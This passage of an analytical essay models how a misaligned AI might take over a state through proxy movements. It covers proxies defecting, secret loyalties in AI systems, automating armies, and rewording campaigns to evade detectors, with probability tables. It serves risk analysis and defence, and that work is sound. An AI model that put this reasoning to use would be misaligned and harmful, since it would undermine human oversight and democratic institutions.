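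The method only estimates the chance of a rare event and does not make the event more likely. An AI would benefit only if a real movement could start where another had stopped. Bréhier assumes that the algorithm can always make a suitable copy, but notes that this is rarely true in practice, even for simulations. Copying is harder still in politics, where an AI could give a failed party's mailing list to a new party but could not copy a popular governor or the trust voters had in her.

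The stages also have to lead to the goal. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the intermediate states as gateways to the rare event, but some political successes are not gateways. A party that wins a region by attacking the rest of the country may have made a national election harder to win.

Even real gains can disappear. Followers may scatter after a defeat or join a rival. A government may seize a movement's money, though not always permanently. According to *Fragile Proxies* (Popovic, 2014), a doctoral thesis on governments that sponsor rebels, Pakistan banned several militant groups in January 2002, froze their accounts and detained their leaders. It soon released the leaders and let them rename their groups if they kept a lower profile.

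A growing movement also attracts more scrutiny. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance of halting the whole programme in the first stage, 5% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth. An AI that keeps every gain then has a 4% chance of taking over the state before someone stops it. If the risk stayed at 5% throughout, the chance would be 23%. Watching large movements closely is therefore more useful when the AI keeps its gains, because it would lose most of them by abandoning a movement near power.

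### When the winner breaks away

An AI that gains an office through a proxy keeps that power only while the proxy cooperates. Governments that sponsor foreign movements have had the same problem. In 1997 Laurent Kabila overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, with backing from Rwanda and Uganda, but he then turned against both countries.

Rwanda and Uganda responded in 1998 by backing a new rebel movement, the RCD. Tamm's *In the Balance* describes how, by 1999, it had split into one group backed by Rwanda and another backed by Uganda. The Ugandan-backed group split again, and by 2002 the Congolese government was sponsoring what remained of it. The MLC, another movement that Uganda supported, held together. Tamm attributes the difference to how sponsors distributed their resources, so an AI might prevent some splits by choosing carefully whom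 to pay.

Such breaks are common. Popovic studied 188 partnerships between governments and rebel groups from 1968 to 2012 and found 100 cases in which rebels defected. In 54 of these they disobeyed the sponsor, for example by refusing a ceasefire it supported, but kept the partnership. In the other 46 they deserted, negotiated with the enemy without approval, or attacked the sponsor. Members of Jaish-e-Mohammad, a militant group that Pakistan had sponsored, were among those who tried to kill Pakistan's president in 2003. But South Africa largely kept control of Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique, for 14 years.

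One partnership could produce several defections, so the 100 cases do not mean that more than half the partnerships broke down. Popovic probably missed many cases, since these relationships are secret. He also left out the kind of break an AI would have most reason to fear, in which rebels break with their sponsors after winning, as Kabila did.

Centralised groups were less likely to defect. Their leaders receive the sponsor's money and decide who gets it, so commanders have to obey. In looser groups, commanders have their own local supporters and income. An AI would therefore find it easier to control a movement with one leader and few local ties. But new parties with strong roots in existing groups tend to do better, so the movements most likely to win may also be the hardest to control.

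Winning office gives a leader new reasons to disobey. A leader installed by a foreign government has to satisfy both that government and the people at home, which the political scientist Alexander Downes calls the competing principals problem (review in Responsible Statecraft, 2021). Doing what the foreign government wants may provoke a revolt, but siding with the people may anger that government. Downes examines two centuries of such cases in *Catastrophic Success* (2023) and finds that installing a leader this way increases the risk of civil war and of the leader's violent removal, without making conflict between the two countries less likely.

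Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, find that installing a new government damages relations with the patron more often than it improves them. In *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* (2018), they write that overthrowing a government is usually the easiest part, and that installing a dictator made hostilities between patron and client more likely.

A foreign patron is often unpopular, but the public can't resent an AI it doesn't know about. The AI could also choose a proxy whose goals were already close to its own, or ask only for things the leader could easily grant, such as permission to build data centres. Still, the leader would have to satisfy voters, generals and a party, and might want to get rid of an adviser who could reveal how the movement had won.

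### Advice, money and affection

However, a leader who depends on the AI may stay loyal to it. If the AI writes the speeches, raises the money and knows which minister is plotting, breaking with it could mean losing power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that AI surveillance should make it easier for a future dictator to control subordinates. If the AI ran that surveillance, it could watch the dictator too.

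The leader's dependence on the AI for money will probably weaken once the leader controls a treasury. Dependence on its advice could last longer, but only if the leader can't get equally good advice elsewhere. Other companies sell AI models, and a president can hire almost anyone. The leader would depend on the AI most if it were far better than every other adviser, or if it had kept the leader from finding out that others were as good.

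Affection might also keep people loyal. A commenter under the post imagined a likeable AI to which several talented people become attached. The AI could bring together people who were unhappy with society and help them trust one another, so that they could win over a politician or discredit the AI's opponents, perhaps without needing its direction. But the commenter also said that people with the most useful skills, such as engineers and security experts, seem unusually resistant to becoming attached to AI.

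Occasional betrayal would do little to protect people from a large programme. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and half of all winning proxies break away, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of producing a loyal winner, instead of 63%, and doubling the number of attempts makes up the difference. If 95% break away, the chance falls to about 5%. Defection could be that common if holding office gives nearly every leader both the means and the motive to leave. A leader who breaks away could also expose the AI and use the government's intelligence services to help find its other movements.

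Several winners loyal to the AI might still fight one another. Two movements that it backs in the same country may want the same presidency. By 2003, Uganda had sponsored seven groups in the Congo war, some of which fought each other. But Popovic argues in *Inter-Rebel Alliances* that sponsors, by deciding whom to support, help determine which rebel groups become allies. An AI could likewise make its help to two leaders conditional on their cooperation, but it might have to explain to each why it was helping the other.

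### From a foothold to control of a state

Forethought's report explains how AI could remove the need to keep human allies loyal. It focuses mainly on people who use AI to seize power, especially heads of state, military officials and the executives of leading AI companies. But the same mechanisms could help a misaligned AI turn a proxy's election victory, or influence over a company, into lasting control.

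Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought describes three ways in which AI that surpasses human experts could change this:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The whole army need not be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, meaning that they appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Systems of this kind could pass the same loyalty on to the systems they help build, until some of them controlled weapons.
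- A small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. An elected leader might use it to win large majorities, prosecute opponents selectively and find legal ways around the courts.

Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice and stop it. Forethought warns that automated research and factories could make this much faster and easier to hide.

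A misaligned AI might then need to achieve much less through persuasion. It would need to put a proxy in office, or win over someone already there, and persuade that person to automate the army and the civil service with systems the AI controlled. The leader could easily break away before the automation, but perhaps not afterwards. Forethought briefly considers a similar case, in which people stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their goals. The coup might succeed until the systems took power themselves.

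Secret loyalties would also let the AI keep its gains after a setback in a way that political movements can't. A few compromised systems could be the source of an entire AI workforce, whereas a loyal governor can't be copied. That workforce would still be in place if one party were banned.

All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems that existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and two of the three mechanisms also require institutions to rely heavily on it. The leader of a poor country might be unable to buy an automated army. An AI that capable might also have faster ways to gain power than spending years building a movement.

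Governments can also make one success less useful to the AI. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose there are three suppliers and the AI has an independent 10% chance of compromising each. Its chance of compromising enough of them for a coup is 27% if it needs only one, 2.8% if it needs two, and 0.1% if it needs all three. The protection would be much weaker if the suppliers' systems shared a flaw, or if one supplier's AI had helped to build the others.

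## Numbers, shared causes and detection in one calculation

Two things can defeat an AI that makes one attempt after another. Society may be closed to all its bids, or investigators may trace a failure back to the AI and end the programme. A single formula can cover both, using four quantities:

- v is the chance that society is open to such bids.
- q is the chance that an attempt succeeds if society is open. If society is closed, no attempt can succeed.
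- d is the halting chance, as before.
- n is the number of attempts the AI can make in succession.

The average success rate per attempt, p, is v × q.

Suppose first that society is open. The AI reaches its second attempt only if the first one fails, which has chance 1 − q, and the failure does not end the programme, which has chance 1 − d. Let r = (1 − q)(1 − d) be the chance of both. The AI then reaches its third attempt with chance r², and attempt k with chance r^(k−1). Each attempt it reaches succeeds with chance q, and it stops at its first success, so the chances add up:

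q + qr + qr² + … + qr^(n−1) = q × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

Since none of this can happen in a closed society,

chance of success = v × q × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

If v is 1 and d is zero, this becomes the original formula for independent attempts. If v is 1 and n grows without limit, it approaches p/(p + (1 − p)d), the limit from the discussion of detection. The formula leaves out learning, because q and d stay fixed, and saved progress, because every attempt starts from nothing.

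### Four programmes with the same average rate

The table applies the formula to four imaginary programmes, each with an average success rate of 1%.

| Programme | v | q | d | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no detection | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9.6% | 99.996% |
| Shared obstacle, no detection | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Independent attempts, detection | 100% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 7.7% | 17% |
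| Shared obstacle and detection | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

The first three rows match earlier results. In the first, a thousand attempts are plenty. In the second, the AI's chance of success can't exceed the chance that society is open. In the third, most programmes end before an attempt with a 1% chance succeeds.

The figure in the last row is four times the 1.7% that comes from multiplying the 10% limit from the shared obstacle by the 17% limit from detection. In an open society, each attempt has a 10% chance of winning and a 4.5% chance of failing and ending the programme, so the AI wins 69% of the time. In a closed society, detection stops programmes that would have failed anyway. Detection therefore cuts the AI's chance of winning by five-sixths when attempts are independent, but by less than a third when they share an obstacle.

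The average rate gives the right answer only for a single attempt, or for a programme that ends at its first failure. The upper limit np doesn't help here, because with 1,000 attempts it is 10, and a probability can't exceed 1.

The rows also differ in what would help the AI most. In the last row, another thousand attempts would add almost nothing. Doubling q or halving d would raise the AI's chance from 6.9% to about 8%, while doubling the chance that society is open would raise it to 14%. In the third row, society is already open, and either doubling q or halving d would raise the AI's chance from 17% to 29%. If defenders raised d from 5% to 10%, the AI's chance would fall from 17% to 9% in the third row, but only from 6.9% to 5.3% in the last.

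### Variety and exposure

An AI can't adjust these quantities separately. Copying one plan saves effort, but the copies tend to fail for the same reasons, and investigators who recognise one may recognise the others. Varied attempts are less likely to fail together and harder for investigators to link, but they take more work to design.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort. If it makes 100 copies of a plan at one unit each, with the values in the last row of the table, it has a 6.9% chance of success. It could instead make 20 different attempts at five units each. If variety makes these independent, with a 1% chance of success each, and lowers the halting chance to 1%, the AI's chance rises to about 17%. Varied attempts would still do better than copies if each took 12 times as much effort as a copy, because copies after the first 20 add very little. An AI with only ten units would do better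 to make ten copies, which give it a 5.5% chance, than two varied attempts, which give it 2%. These assumptions favor the AI, since variety can't remove an obstacle that blocks every kind of attempt.

Accounts that post the same text do seem to attract enforcement. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that mostly posted texts repeated across several accounts. X had suspended 96.79% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. The median time between an account's first and last posts was about 1.8 days. Most of the posts were spam or empty phrases, and fewer than four in 10,000 made political claims. X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts, so it may have suspended these for something other than repetition. The method also can't find accounts that vary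 their wording.

Changing the wording of a message now takes very little effort. According to *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026), posts on the same theme were nearly identical in 2016, as retweets would be, while posts from 2024 were close in meaning but worded differently. This change is consistent with the use of generative AI but does not prove it.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well rewording hides a campaign. They inserted AI-written campaigns into real messages from up to 195 public channels on the messaging platform Telegram, so they knew which channels a detector should find. Most campaigns had ten invented channels, which published ordinary posts as cover and together promoted a fictional story.

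Searching for identical text found every copied campaign but did no better than chance once each channel used its own wording. Searching for posts made at the same moment failed when the channels spread their posts over six hours. Comparing the meaning of posts found nearly all the channels in campaigns that promoted their story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each channel promoted a vague story only once a day, the ten most suspicious channels included an average of one campaign channel or fewer.

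An AI can reword its messages with almost no effort, but it may also have to send them less often to stay hidden, and so reach fewer people. Rewording also doesn't remove a shared cause of failure, since messages can vary more in wording without containing more ideas, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found with metaphors. If better disguise cut the chance of being halted in the last row of the table from 5% to 1%, the AI's chance of success would rise from 6.9% to 9.2%. It could not exceed 10% unless the attempts depended less on the same conditions.

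Catching quiet campaigns also means suspecting more innocent people. To find 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector that compared meanings had to flag about 17% of the genuine channels. It flagged 30% of the genuine channels on alternative geopolitics but none of the Israeli ones, though some of the groups were small. A platform that acted on these results would treat some political communities much more harshly than others.

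Detection may become harder as more people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote both the campaign posts and the ordinary ones. Ordinary channels in the simulation were about 40 times as similar to one another as real Telegram channels are, and no detector could reliably pick out the campaign. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem because one model wrote everything, but it shows that detectors can use similarity to find a campaign only when other channels are more varied.

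All these tests involved finding channels or accounts within one campaign. To link separate movements, investigators would have to notice similar methods, money or advisers. An AI could vary those too, but doing so would take more resources. Schroeder and colleagues accept that attackers will adapt, and say technical defences should mainly aim to make attacks more complex and expensive rather than to prevent all of them. In the formula, such defences could reduce n as well as raise d.

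### What a run of failures shows

If an observer has watched several attempts fail, whether to expect more failures depends on what might have caused the earlier ones.

Suppose the observer knows that society is either open, with q = 10%, or closed, and begins with a 10% chance that it is open. By Bayes' rule, one failure changes this chance from v to

v(1 − q) / (v(1 − q) + 1 − v).

The numerator is the chance that society is open and the attempt fails anyway, and the denominator is the total chance of failure. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) uses the same rule for people deciding whether to keep trying a risky option that may never yield a reward. The first failure lowers the chance that society is open from 10% to 9.1%. After ten failures it is 3.7%, and after 20 it is 1.3%. The next attempt then has a 0.13% chance of success, and a thousand more attempts have at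 most a 1.3% chance of producing a success.

If instead every attempt is known to have a fixed, independent 1% chance of success, 20 failures neither raise nor lower the chance that the twenty-first attempt succeeds. At least one of the next thousand attempts would still almost certainly succeed.

In practice an observer won't know which of these descriptions is right, and it takes hundreds of failures to tell them apart. A run of 20 failures has a 91% chance under the first description and an 82% chance under the second, so an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of the first at only 53%. Before any attempts, this observer should have put the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts at 55%. After 20 failures, the chance for the next thousand is still 48% if nobody stops the AI.

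The AI would face a similar puzzle. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a person who can pay to invent new approaches to a problem without knowing which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound approach works 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard, with easy and hard equally likely. After the first approach fails, its chance of being sound falls to 33%. If a second approach also fails, the first approach's chance of being sound rises to 38%, because the problem is now more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against that approach.

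Wu shows that the best strategy for a person facing a hard problem in his model is to alternate between new approaches and ones set aside earlier. The person eventually stops inventing approaches if the problem is impossible, but never stops if it is solvable. An AI might therefore return to a kind of movement that observers had written off. However, failures in Wu's model waste only time and effort, whereas each of the AI's failures could end its programme. An AI that concluded society was probably closed might do better to make no attempts for a while, and observers could wrongly conclude that it had given up.

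### Failures nobody sees and failures that prove little

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how to learn from failed attempts without concluding too much from them. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they combined two years of unsuccessful searches into a map of where the wreck might be. Each failed search lowered the probability that the wreck was in the area covered, and lowered it more when the search would have been more likely to find a wreck there. The map guided a new search in 2011, which found the wreck within a week.

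Ships had already listened for the aircraft's two underwater beacons in that area and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues had estimated a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon if each survived the crash independently, but only 72% if both survived or failed together, and they settled on 77%. Both beacons had probably failed. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that if they had ruled out the searched area completely, the map would have excluded the place where the wreck lay.

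Applying the same method to bids for power requires asking what an observer would have seen if an attempt had succeeded. A party might win office without anyone discovering that an AI was behind it. If half of all successes would look like failures, 20 apparent failures lower the chance that society is open from 10% to 3.8%, compared with 1.3% if every success would be detected.

Undetected failures have the opposite effect. If 20 visible failures were only a fifth of the total, society would have defeated about 100 attempts, and the chance that it was open would be about 0.0003%. But discovering the other 80 would also show that investigators had missed most of the programme, so the observer should worry less about v and more about d.

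We also learn little about a stronger AI from a weak one's failures. Suppose the first AI would have succeeded only 1% of the time even in an open society. Its 20 failures then lower the chance that society is open from 10% to only 8.3%. A later, more capable AI that would succeed 10% of the time in an open society has almost the same chance of success as if nobody had tried before. Human staff ran the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, so it is weak evidence about AI campaigns for the same reason.

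Twenty failures lower the chance that society is open to 1.3%, but a closed society can later open, perhaps through a war or a financial crisis. Suppose this has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that society then stays open. If nobody makes another attempt, the chance that it is open will be back above 10% within five years.
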